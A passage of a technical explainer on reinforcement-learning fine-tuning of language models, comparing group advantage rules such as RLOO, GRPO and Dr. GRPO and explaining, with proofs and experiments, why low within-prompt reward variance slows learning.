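where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reward is the most probable value of z given all the verdicts and a normal prior. Two responses with equal points can therefore get different rewards if they passed different criteria.

In groups of eight, the within-prompt share on medical questions was 15.7 percent with points and 17.5 percent with RRT. On science questions it was 17.6 and 24.1 percent. The shares are low partly because judges often give all responses in a group the same verdict on a criterion. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, this happened for 60 percent of the medical criteria and 69 percent of the science criteria. Under a points system, such a criterion changes every score in the group by the same amount, so it adds nothing to the differences within the group.

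These shares also show the bias from small groups. Yazdani and colleagues drew groups of different sizes from the same 48 responses per prompt, and the share for medical points rose from 9.2 percent with two responses to 17.3 percent with 32. Dividing by G would produce almost exactly this rise, since correcting for it by dividing each measured share by 1 − 1/G gives 17.6 to 18.4 percent at every group size. After the same correction, the shares for points and RRT are about 18 and 20 percent on medical questions, and about 20 and 28 percent on science questions.

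RRT had the larger within-prompt share in all twelve combinations of dataset and policy, by a factor of 1.2 to 2.2. Its effect on training was less consistent. Across four datasets, the 4-billion-parameter policy trained with RRT met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than the one trained with points. For the other two policies, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 percentage points. Each figure comes from a single training run per dataset, so small differences mean little. All the runs used GRPO, which divides centred scores by σ, so a uniformly wider spread could not by itself have changed the updates. Any gain had to come from breaking ties or changing the order or relative spacing of responses.

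## How group scores become advantages

Group-based methods subtract a baseline from each score, and some then divide the result by the standard deviation of the group or of the whole batch. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives prompt B's differences of hundredths of a point as much weight as prompt A's differences of whole points, while dividing by the batch's gives B's differences almost none.

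### Why a baseline adds no bias

For one prompt x, the gradient of the policy's expected score is

∇E[r] = E[r × ∇ log π(y | x)],

where the average runs over responses y sampled from the policy. Researchers call an update based on this formula REINFORCE. Subtracting a number b from every score changes the right-hand side by −b × E[∇ log π]. Because ∇ log π equals ∇π/π,

E[∇ log π] = Σ π × (∇π/π) = Σ ∇π = ∇ Σ π = ∇1 = 0,

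with the sums running over all possible responses. The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero and b drops out of the average update.

The proof works for any b that doesn't depend on the response. If b were the response's own score, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

The value of b still affects the noise in each update. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) describes a simple choice, the moving average of all scores so far in training. This takes almost no computation, but it gives every prompt the same b. With b = 2.75, the average over A and B, all four responses to A get a negative advantage and all four responses to B get a positive one.

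### The leave-one-out baseline

With several responses per prompt, the other responses can supply the baseline. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) uses

advantage of response i = rᵢ − (sum of the other scores)/(G − 1).

The policy samples its responses independently, so the other scores don't depend on response i and the proof above applies. Ahmadian and colleagues credit the estimator to Kool and colleagues (2019) and apply it to RLHF. For A's best response, the other three scores average 0, so the advantage is 2 − 0 = 2. The four advantages are 2.0, 0.67, −0.67 and −2.0 for A, and 0.027, 0.013, −0.013 and −0.027 for B.

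Ahmadian and colleagues compared REINFORCE-style updates with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method that needs a value model, using learned reward models for dialogue and summarization. The simplest REINFORCE-style method beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percent in win rate, and RLOO beat PPO too. When they varied a PPO setting that adds bias to reduce variance, the reward was highest with no bias and fell steadily as the bias grew. They argue that this is because a pretrained policy already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so the updates are less noisy than in other uses of reinforcement learning and reducing their variance doesn't justify adding much bias.

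### GRPO: subtract the group mean, divide by σ

The formula in *DeepSeekMath* is

advantage of response i = (rᵢ − m)/σ,

where m is the group mean and σ the within-group standard deviation.

The mean m includes response i's own score, so the proof for baselines doesn't cover it. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this costs only a constant factor. Let bᵢ be the mean of the other G − 1 scores. The total of all scores is Gm, and it is also rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ. Therefore

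rᵢ − m = rᵢ − [rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ]/G = (G − 1)/G × (rᵢ − bᵢ).

Centring, which subtracts the group's mean score, gives each response (G − 1)/G times its RLOO advantage, where G is the number of responses in the group. With four responses the factor is 0.75, so A's best response has an advantage of 1.5 under centring and 2.0 under RLOO. With 64 responses the factor is 0.98, so the two methods give nearly the same advantages.

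A higher learning rate can make up for this factor if all groups are the same size. If the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, the factor also increases the penalty's weight relative to the score. With four responses per group, that weight is a third higher with centring than with RLOO. Dividing the group's summed update by G − 1 instead of G removes the factor, and *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) uses that divisor in its RLOO objective.

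The division by σ has larger effects, and a few lines of algebra give the main ones.

**Shifting or rescaling the scores doesn't change the advantages.** Replacing every score r with ar + c, where a is positive, changes the mean from m to am + c and the standard deviation from σ to aσ. The advantage is then (ar + c − am − c)/(aσ) = (r − m)/σ, the same as before, so multiplying every score by ten trains the same policy.

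The squared advantages in a group sum to G, because the squared deviations from m sum to Gσ² by definition and each deviation is divided by σ. With the sample standard deviation (divisor G − 1), they sum to G − 1.

**No advantage exceeds √(G − 1).** The advantages sum to zero and their squares sum to G. If one advantage is a, the other G − 1 sum to −a, and their squares sum to at least a²/(G − 1), which is the sum when they are all equal. Adding a² gives a² × G/(G − 1), which can't exceed G, so a² is at most G − 1. The limit is 1.73 for four responses, 2.65 for eight and 7.94 for 64, and a response reaches it when all the others have the same score. With the sample standard deviation, the limit is (G − 1)/√G, or 1.5 for four responses.

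For the example, GRPO gives

A: 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34

B: 1.26, 0.63, −0.63, −1.26.

A's scores are 71 times as spread out as B's, but the advantages are almost the same. They differ slightly because A's scores are evenly spaced and B's have a wider gap in the middle. Hugging Face's trainer uses the sample standard deviation, so it would give 1.16 and 0.39 for A and 1.10 and 0.55 for B.

When a group's scores are nearly equal, σ approaches zero, but the numerator of the advantage shrinks with it, so the advantage stays below √(G − 1). This contradicts a common complaint about GRPO, made by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *REINFORCE++*, that the advantage explodes in such groups. The multiplier on score differences, 1/σ, does explode. It is 0.89 for A and 1/0.0158, or 63, for B.

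In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate how large this multiplier can get for different kinds of reward. With 0/1 rewards and eight responses, σ lies between 0.33 and 0.5 unless all the rewards are equal, so the multiplier varies by a factor of at most 1.51. Fractional rewards put no such lower limit on σ. Li and colleagues trained models to recommend films and other items to people on Reddit, where several users had answered each request. Suppose the reward for a title is the share of those users who named it. If one list in the group contains a title that 1 of 40 users named, and the other lists contain no title that any user named, that title gets the same advantage as one that all 40 named. One run with this reward diverged, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. A different model, with a control on list length, trained normally on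 the same kind of reward, so Li and colleagues treat the 40-fold amplification as a worst case.

Hu and colleagues make a separate and sounder objection, that an unusual score changes its own divisor. Suppose the scores on a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and one response lies e above the true mean. The expected within-group variance is then

(G − 1)(e² + G − 1)/G².

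With four responses, the expected variance is 0.56 if e is 0 and 2.25 if e is 3. The divisor is about twice as large when e is 3, so GRPO compresses exceptional scores more than ordinary ones. With 64 responses, the divisor is only about 7 percent larger. Hu and colleagues present this as a proof that the estimator is biased, but their definition of unbiased requires the expected advantage to equal e. Dividing by any constant other than 1 would generally fail that test too, without changing the direction of the update for the prompt. The distortion comes from using a divisor that varies with the score.

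*DeepSeekMath* also tried a version that scores each reasoning step. It subtracts the mean of all step scores in the group, divides by their standard deviation, and gives each token the sum of the normalized scores for the current step and all later ones. These sums can exceed √(G − 1). If ten steps remain and each has a normalized score of 0.5, the next token gets an advantage of 5.

### Dr. GRPO: centring alone

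*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which drops the division by σ and keeps only rᵢ − m, because dividing by σ gives some prompts more weight than others. This advantage equals the RLOO advantage multiplied by (G − 1)/G.

Without the division, multiplying all scores by ten makes every advantage ten times as large, and advantages have no upper limit. Hugging Face's documentation warns that update sizes then depend on the raw reward scale and on what is in the batch. This is a small problem with a checker, whose rewards are always 0 or 1, but anyone switching to a different reward model would probably need to retune the learning rate.

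Dr. GRPO also divides the summed token loss of each response by a constant instead of by the response's length. The original GRPO loss averages over the tokens of each response, so a token in a 1,000-token response gets a tenth of the weight of one in a 100-token response. This reinforces short correct responses more strongly per token, but it also penalizes long wrong responses less per token, which can teach the policy to write long wrong answers.

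*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* tested both changes together on math problems with a checker. GRPO kept producing longer responses even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. Dr. GRPO did not, and its wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's. The test can't separate the effects of the two changes, but the difference in length fits the change in the loss better than the removal of σ.

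### Dividing by the spread of the whole batch

A third option still subtracts the group mean but divides by one standard deviation for the whole batch. Because every prompt has the same divisor, A's larger score differences stay larger than B's, and multiplying all scores by ten doesn't change the advantages. The usual sources are two papers from 2025, which compute the divisor differently.

Hu and colleagues subtract each group's mean, then divide by the standard deviation of the centred scores over the batch. They call this variant REINFORCE++ with baseline. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for mathematical reasoning, introduced Lite PPO. This method also combines the group mean with a batch standard deviation, but its formula for batch normalization uses the standard deviation of the raw rewards. Hugging Face's trainer offers this method as its "batch" setting, and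 Swift's *REINFORCE++*, a documentation page for another training library, states that the setting uses the original rewards.

The raw scores in groups A and B have a standard deviation of 2.38, while the centred scores have a standard deviation of 0.79, because only the raw figure includes the gap between the two group means. If adding a constant to one group's scores closed that gap, A's highest advantage, calculated by dividing by the raw standard deviation, would rise from 0.63 to 1.90.

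| Rule | Advantages for A | Advantages for B |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | ±2.00, ±0.67 | ±0.027, ±0.013 |
| Centring alone (Dr. GRPO) | ±1.50, ±0.50 | ±0.020, ±0.010 |
| GRPO | ±1.34, ±0.45 | ±1.26, ±0.63 |
| Group mean, batch deviation of raw scores | ±0.63, ±0.21 | ±0.008, ±0.004 |
| Group mean, batch deviation of centred scores | ±1.90, ±0.63 | ±0.025, ±0.013 |

With a reward model, the centred version seems clearly better, since the offsets carry no reliable information. With a checker, the difference is smaller. For example, if half the prompts have a success rate of 0.1 and half have a success rate of 0.9, the raw standard deviation is 0.5 and the centred one is about 0.3.

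Batch division allows much larger individual advantages than GRPO. If a checker scores 128 groups of eight responses and only one of the 1,024 responses is wrong, that response has a centred score of −0.875. GRPO divides this by the group's σ of 0.33 and gets −2.65. The centred scores over the batch have a standard deviation of only 0.029, so batch division gives −29.9. The explosion that Hu and colleagues attribute to GRPO can therefore also happen with a batch divisor, when scores are equal within almost every group. In one experiment, *Part I* found that removing the standard deviation from batch normalization made training more stable on easy problems, where nearly all responses were soon correct, but made little difference on hard problems.

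Hu and colleagues also have a version that replaces the group mean with the batch mean, so it can train on a single response per prompt. It would give A's best response an advantage of −0.31 and B's worst +0.94. These offsets cancel on average but add noise to every step. In their test with a reward model trained on about 700,000 preference pairs, this version still scored 46.7 on a chat benchmark with one response per prompt, compared with 46.8 for GRPO and 44.6 for RLOO with four responses per prompt. Covering more prompts with the same number of responses may make up for the noise.

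### Do the divisors lead to different results?

Experiments with checkers and similar 0/1 rewards have given conflicting results. *Part I* trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and found that dividing by the batch's standard deviation gave better accuracy than dividing by the group's. It attributes the gain to smaller updates. A lower learning rate would also make the updates smaller, so the result may be weak evidence about the divisor itself.

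Hu and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems with Python. REINFORCE++ with baseline averaged 24.1 percent over five benchmarks and GRPO averaged 22.6 percent, but the two runs also used different KL penalties. About 70 percent of the net gain came from a single benchmark, AIME 2025, and GRPO was slightly ahead on AIME 2024.

*Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral's reasoning model, compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the standard deviation of a minibatch (part of a batch), and not dividing. It found no significant difference in test results or in the growth of response length. Mistral chose the minibatch version to avoid giving very easy and very hard questions extra weight.

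Li and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, with ten pairings of model and dataset in which only the divisor changed. They measured the share of titles named by Reddit users that appeared in the model's top 20. Dividing by the group's standard deviation did better in six pairings, by up to 1.2 points, and dividing by the batch's did better in four, by up to 0.35. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) offers a possible reason for the mixed results. Its theory predicts that dividing by each group's standard deviation helps while the prompts still being learned differ a lot, and helps little once only a few similar prompts remain.

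### One extreme score

If the reward model scores A's best response 20 instead of 2, the group mean rises from 0.5 to 5 and σ rises from 1.12 to 8.69.

| Rule | Score 20 | Score 1 | Score 0 | Score −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 20.0 | −5.33 | −6.67 | −8.00 |
| Centring alone | 15.0 | −4.00 | −5.00 | −6.00 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.46 | −0.58 | −0.69 |
| Median and median absolute deviation | 19.5 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 |
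| Standardized ranks | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

Under GRPO, the second-best response's advantage drops from 0.45 to −0.46, so the update now makes a good response less likely. The outlier's own advantage looks normal, at just under the limit of 1.73, but the other three advantages, which were spaced 0.89 apart, are now spaced 0.12 apart. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves the general result that, as one score grows without limit, its advantage stays bounded and so doesn't reveal the size of the error, while the differences among all the other advantages shrink to zero.

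RLOO and centring preserve those differences, but the outlier gets an advantage of 20 with RLOO or 15 with centring and can dominate the whole update. The other three advantages still all become negative. Dividing the centred scores by their standard deviation across the batch has an intermediate effect. If one of 128 groups of four like A contains the outlier, that standard deviation rises from 1.12 to 1.35. The outlier gets an advantage of 11, and the advantages in the other 127 groups shrink by 17 percent.

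*MC-GRPO* (2026) subtracts the median score instead of the mean and divides by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the scores from their median. In the example, the median stays at 0.5 and the median absolute deviation stays at 1, so the other three responses keep the same advantages as before. But the rule does not limit the outlier's own advantage, which is 19.5.

Changing only the centre isn't enough. Subtracting the median but dividing by the root mean square distance from it gives advantages of 1.99, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.15. The second-best response has a positive advantage again, but the outlier still makes the differences between the other three very small. The median absolute deviation is zero whenever more than half of the scores are equal, which is common with a checker, so a rule that divides by it needs a fallback for such groups.

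Using ranks instead of scores limits the outlier's advantage and keeps the outlier from distorting the other advantages. It also discards all distances between scores, so A, B and the group with the outlier would get identical advantages. This is a reasonable trade-off if the reward model's ordering is reliable but the distances between its scores are not.

An extreme score may also come from a response that really is better. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) gives rare high scores extra weight, the opposite of what the median and rank rules do. The method, TailRL, requires rewards between 0 and 1. At every threshold in that range, it divides one unit of credit equally among the responses that score above it, so a response that alone exceeds a threshold gets all the credit there. With A's original scores rescaled to 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0,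 the centred advantages are 0.36, 0.03, −0.14 and −0.25. The best response gets 13 times the advantage of the second-best, compared with three times under GRPO.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues report that TailRL learned to solve mazes from policies that initially succeeded in 0.01 percent of attempts, while methods based on the average reward failed. It also kept finding faster programs in a code task where GRPO and RLOO ended up copying the input. Success in a maze and program speed can be measured directly, but an unusually high score from a learned reward model is more likely to be an error, which TailRL would amplify.

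Centring has a different effect in TailRL than in RLOO. TailRL's weights depend on the whole group, so subtracting their average changes the objective slightly, as if the group had one fewer response.

### The small constant in the denominator

When all scores in a group are equal, GRPO's formula gives 0/0, so implementations add a small constant ε to the denominator. A function in NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo* uses an ε and also skips responses whose group has zero standard deviation.

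The constant also shrinks the advantages in groups with a very small σ. With the value that Li and colleagues use, 0.0001, A's advantages barely change and B's fall by 0.6 percent. In a group whose σ is also 0.0001, the constant halves the advantages. Shrinking them can be useful when scores that should be equal differ only through rounding. If half the scores in a group are 5 and the other half are 5.000001, the advantages are ±0.005 with this ε. With an ε of 10⁻⁸ they would be ±0.98, nearly as large as if the scores really differed.

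Because ε is fixed, GRPO's advantages depend partly on the scale of the scores. Dividing B's scores by 100 would reduce its advantages by 39 percent. A reward model whose scores fall in a very narrow range may need a smaller ε.

The effect of ε also depends on where it is added. Hu and colleagues write σ + ε, while *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* adds the constant to the variance before taking the square root. Adding 0.0001 to the variance keeps the denominator from falling below 0.01, and B's advantages fall by 15 percent instead of 0.6 percent. Copying the number from one implementation to another can therefore change the training of low-spread groups. Hugging Face's trainer has a separate setting named epsilon, 0.2 by default, which limits how much a token's change in probability can count when the trainer makes several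 updates on the same responses.

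## Why low variance slows learning

A policy learns little from a prompt when its likely responses all get about the same score, even if the responses are all poor. This applies to methods that preserve the size of score differences, such as RLOO or subtracting the group's mean score without dividing by its standard deviation, σ. GRPO does divide by σ, which fully solves the problem when the scores are merely close together, but only partly solves it when they are equal because good responses are very rare.

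### A limit on the gradient

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a limit on the gradient of a prompt's expected score. If scores lie between −1 and 1,

‖∇E[r]‖ ≤ 6Lγσ^(2/3).

The left side is the length of the gradient vector, and L is the length of a response in tokens. Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores over all responses the policy might give, weighted by their probability, rather than over one sampled group. The factor γ measures how strongly the parameters affect the network's logits, the raw numbers that the softmax function turns into token probabilities. The average score doesn't appear in the formula, so a policy whose responses all score −0.9 has as small a gradient as one whose responses all score 0.9.

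The proof splits the responses into those whose scores are more than a distance c from the mean and those whose scores are closer. By Chebyshev's inequality, the distant ones have a total probability of at most σ²/c² and contribute at most 4Lγσ²/c² to the gradient. The closer ones can be very probable, but the softmax limits their effect. Raising one token's logit changes the expected score by the token's probability times the difference between the expected score after choosing that token and the expected score before choosing. If all scores are within c of the mean, this difference is at most 2c, so the closer responses contribute at most 2Lγc. Setting c = σ^(2/3) turns the two limits into 4Lγσ^(2/3) and 2Lγσ^(2/3), which add up to the result.

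A shorter argument gives a tighter limit. Subtracting the policy's mean score m leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so it equals E[(r − m)∇ log π]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most σ times the root-mean-square length of ∇ log π, which is itself at most 2Lγ. Therefore

‖∇E[r]‖ ≤ 2Lγσ.

*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a study of language-model agents, uses a limit of this form. Prompt A's σ is 71 times prompt B's, so the upper limit on the length of A's gradient is 17 times B's under the 2023 formula and 71 times B's under the linear one. A large σ makes a large gradient possible but doesn't guarantee one.

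PPO has the same problem. Razin and colleagues show that its gradient differs from the plain policy gradient by an amount at most proportional to how far the policy has moved since it generated the current responses. That distance is zero at the start of each round of updates, so the two gradients are equal at that point.

Earlier theory had shown that gradients vanish when a policy almost always gives the same response, which language models rarely do. But they can give thousands of different responses that all receive the same low score, and the 2023 theorem covers this case too.

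### Why Adam does not repair it

Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales each parameter's update according to the size of its recent gradients, which are computed over the whole batch. If a batch contains A and B, Adam enlarges or shrinks their combined gradient, and B's share of it stays tiny. Raising the learning rate doesn't fix this either, because it also scales the combined gradient.

Multiplying every score by ten doesn't speed up learning much. It raises the variance a hundredfold, but it enlarges the sampling noise in the gradient along with the signal. Razin and colleagues (2025) report that such rescaling did not change the trends in preliminary experiments. The Adam optimizer is probably part of the reason, since it largely cancels a uniform change in gradient size.

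The KL penalty worsens the problem because its gradient does not depend on the scores. Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into six equal groups by the variance of their rewards and measured the gradients separately. The gradient from the task reward grew with the variance, while the gradient from the KL penalty and a similar term for randomness stayed flat. On the prompts with the least variance, the update therefore came mostly from terms unrelated to the task.

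### The first experiments

In their 2023 experiments, Razin and colleagues used PPO and Adam to train GPT-2 and T5-base on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. Both models were small and already old. In three of the datasets, many prompts had a reward standard deviation (σ) near zero and a low average reward before training. On NarrativeQA, where the task is to answer questions about a text, the pretrained model often continued the text instead of answering, so nearly all its likely responses were about equally bad.

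Reinforcement learning changed average reward least on prompts whose rewards initially had a low standard deviation (σ). On NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial σ and the size of the change in its average reward was 0.48 with reinforcement learning and 0.05 with supervised training on example answers.

Poor exploration could also explain this result, since a policy that never samples a good answer can't learn from it. To rule that out, the researchers built small classification tasks where they could compute the exact gradient over every label. They first trained a network to spread its probability over several labels for each example, then rewarded a label outside that set. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning could not reach a high reward on these examples in a reasonable time. Supervised training did so quickly, because its loss directly raises the probability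 of the right answer, even when that probability is very low.

For a simple linear classifier, they also proved that the time until the classifier gets an example right grows at least as 1/σ² with reinforcement learning and at most as ln(1/σ) with supervised training. At σ = 0.01, these bounds are 10,000 and about 4.6, ignoring constants.

On NarrativeQA, plain reinforcement learning reached a training reward of 0.101. The usual remedies did not help. The best of nine variants with higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures or a bonus for randomness reached 0.080. Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning reached 0.537. On some datasets, a much smaller supervised stage was enough. After supervised training on 1 percent of the inputs for 40 percent of the steps, reinforcement learning reached 96 percent of the reward it achieved after the full supervised stage. A few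 examples apparently teach the model to attempt the task, after which its responses differ enough in quality to learn from.

None of these experiments used rewards learned from human feedback. Most RLHF training now begins with a supervised stage, so prompts on which every response fails in the same way are probably less common in RLHF than in GRUE.

### From a small gradient to a long wait

A small gradient at the start doesn't prove that training will be slow, because the gradient might grow quickly after a few steps. In 2025, Razin and colleagues closed this gap. They proved that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the training objective are small too, which prevents the gradient from growing quickly. The time needed to raise the expected reward on a prompt by a fixed amount is at least

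C × (average within-prompt variance)^(−1/3),

where the average runs over the training prompts under the initial policy. C depends on the desired gain, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and the network. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time by a factor of 10. The result applies to the ground-truth reward as well as the proxy reward, since both can rise only if the policy changes.

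The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, and its bound weakens if the network's logits become much more sensitive to the parameters during training. More importantly, the theorem gives only a minimum learning time. That minimum is long when variance is low, but learning can still be slow when variance is high.

*ReDit* (2025) draws a stronger conclusion than the theorem supports. It treats training time as inversely proportional to reward variance and concludes that adding random noise to discrete rewards should speed up learning. But noise that is independent of the response doesn't change each response's expected reward, so it doesn't change the expected gradient either. The method did converge faster in the paper's experiments, so something else must explain the speedup, perhaps the noise's effect on groups whose rewards would otherwise all be equal and produce no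 gradient.

### Accuracy and variance are separate qualities

Benchmarks usually measure a reward model's accuracy, the share of response pairs it puts in the right order. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so scaling them all down by the same factor lowers their variance without changing the accuracy.

Razin and colleagues use this to prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow. They place all the model's scores within a tiny interval, in the correct order. They then construct a second model that gives one good response the top score but ranks nearly all other pairs wrongly. With 1,000 possible responses, the second model's accuracy is at most 0.2 percent, yet training with it takes time at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the initial probability of the good response. The proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number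 for each response.

The construction is extreme, and accuracy still matters. An inaccurate reward model is more likely to lead to over-optimization if training runs long. For best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

The best reward model also depends on the policy. Suppose two responses are both excellent, but one reward model gives a high score only to the first and another only to the second. A policy that already writes the first response fairly often learns quickly from the first model. The second model gives nearly all of that policy's responses the same low score, so learning from it can take arbitrarily long. The reverse is true for a policy that favours the second response, so no single ranking of reward models holds for every policy.

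### The test with Pythia

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO, using the five reward models whose within-prompt variances ranged from 0.31 to 0.63. These models differ in the share of their training data that compares the policy's own responses rather than existing ones. ArmoRM again served as the ground truth. They also made a sixth reward model by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half the prompts, which gave it perfect accuracy but low variance.

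| Reward model | Within-prompt variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on existing responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% own responses | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% own responses | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% own responses | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% own responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
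| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the training reward after one epoch and at 0.83 with the gain in the ground-truth reward. Accuracy alone predicted neither gain. Its correlations with the ground-truth gain were −0.28 when measured on the policy's own responses and −0.51 on existing ones. The average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly with the ground-truth gain, at 0.94. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised the ground-truth reward faster than training on the ground truth did, though the gains from proxies levelled off sooner.

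These correlations come from six reward models, and the sixth, an artificial one, has a large influence on them. Across the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses have a correlation of 0.999, so we can't tell from those five which of the two matters. Only the artificial model separates them, but using it is much like switching off half the training prompts, which would slow learning under most theories.

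The link between variance and ground-truth gain was also weaker in four further versions of the experiment. All four used a smaller Pythia model, and three also changed the initial fine-tuning, the ground-truth model or the scaling of the scores. The correlation with the training reward stayed between 0.66 and 0.94, but the correlation with the ground-truth reward fell to between 0.26 and 0.41. Variance seems to predict how fast a policy changes better than it predicts whether the policy improves.

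### High variance in the wrong direction

RM-Gemma-2B, a public reward model, illustrates the difference. Razin and colleagues compared it with three other public models on several policies. These are the results for Pythia-1B, with gains in standardized units and GRPO runs alongside the RLOO ones:

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Training-reward gain, RLOO / GRPO | Ground-truth gain, RLOO / GRPO |
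|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.405 | 70.0% | 0.322 / 0.296 | 0.176 / 0.131 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.528 | 70.0% | 0.272 / 0.229 | 0.148 / 0.067 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.544 | 70.5% | 0.457 / 0.430 | 0.173 / 0.101 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.549 | 63.9% | 0.474 / 0.477 | 0.108 / 0.080 |

With RLOO, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and produced the largest gain in its own score, but the smallest gain in the ground-truth reward. On responses from the existing dataset, it was about as accurate as GRM-Gemma-2-2B (80.0 percent versus 80.2 percent), so its weakness showed only on the policy's own responses.

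The best reward model depended on which language model was being trained, as the theory predicts. With RLOO, GRM-Gemma-2-2B was narrowly best for Pythia-1B, RM-Tulu-V2-8B for a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B for the official instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B.

### A good start can end in a stall

The theorem uses the variance at the start of training, and this can change. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show how a policy can learn its way into a region of low variance. In their simplest setting, the logit of response y grows at the rate

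π(y) × (r(y) − m),

where m is the policy's current mean score. A mediocre response with a high probability can therefore grow faster than an excellent one with a low probability.

Suppose the best response scores 1 and has a probability of 1 percent, a mediocre one scores 0.8 and has a probability of 20 percent, and all the others score −1. The mean is −0.62 and the standard deviation is 0.74, so learning starts quickly. But the mediocre response's logit grows 17.5 times as fast as the best one's. If the policy ends up giving the mediocre response 99.9 percent and the best one 0.1 percent, the standard deviation is only 0.006, and progress towards the best response is extremely slow.

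In this setting, the policy would learn faster from a reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre response a low score than from the ground truth. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough. The result depends on the two responses being unrelated. If they are similar, learning the mediocre one may bring the policy closer to the best one.

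This is another reason why accuracy predicts ground-truth gain poorly. Shang and colleagues used RLOO to train four language models with 13 reward models, and found correlations between accuracy and ground-truth gain that were all below 0.4 and sometimes negative. They then stopped counting a wrong ranking as an error when the worse responses all scored below the policy's mean, since training pushes such responses down anyway. The revised measure usually predicted the gain better, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4. Runs with GRPO gave similar results.

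### What survives under GRPO

The two Razin papers analyse the plain expected score, which GRPO does not maximize. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that, with right-or-wrong rewards and under idealized assumptions, GRPO maximizes an increasing function of the success rate. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* describes dividing by σ as a way of adapting the step size, with larger steps on prompts where σ is small.

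Dividing the linear limit by σ leaves 2Lγ, which no longer shrinks with the variance. Dividing the 2023 limit by σ leaves 6Lγσ^(−1/3), which grows as σ falls. Neither result implies that GRPO's update must vanish at low variance, but the update can still vanish for other reasons.

If low variance comes from scores that are close together, GRPO's division by the standard deviation solves the problem. Rescaling a prompt's scores doesn't change GRPO's advantages, so the artificial reward model in the Pythia test would train almost the same policy under GRPO as ArmoRM, apart from the effect of the small constant in the denominator. Razin and colleagues did not run this test with GRPO.

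Dividing by the standard deviation σ only partly helps when variance is low because good responses are rare. Suppose only one response is correct and the policy gives it probability p. The derivative of the success rate with respect to that response's logit is p(1 − p), which equals the reward variance σ². Dividing by σ leaves σ, which still goes to zero with p. As p falls from 0.5 to 0.0001, the plain gradient shrinks by a factor of 2,500 and the divided one by a factor of 50. The policy must also sample the correct response to learn from it, and at p = 0.0001 more than 99.9 percent of groups of eight would contain only wrong responses and provide no learning signal.

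The GRPO runs with public reward models only partly fit this explanation. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all three policies and also produced the largest training-reward gain for each. But the runs sampled two responses per prompt, and when two scores differ, GRPO always assigns them advantages of 1 and −1, however large the gap. A wider spread could therefore have affected the updates only through the KL penalty.

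The unit of measurement is part of the explanation. An improvement of one within-prompt standard deviation is a larger gain in score if the reward model has a larger within-prompt spread. Dividing each gain by the square root of the variance reduces RM-Gemma-2B's lead over GRM-Gemma-2-2B on Pythia-1B from 61 to 38 percent. The rest may come from what the reward model scores highly. If that is something a policy can easily change, such as length, the score will rise quickly under any method.

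Variance did not predict the ground-truth gain in these runs. On Pythia-1B, the reward model with the lowest variance produced the largest gain. On the fine-tuned Llama, the four gains were too close to separate, at 0.274 to 0.290. How well a reward model worked still depended on the policy, since GRM-Llama-3.2-3B did worst on Pythia-1B and best on the instruction-tuned Llama.

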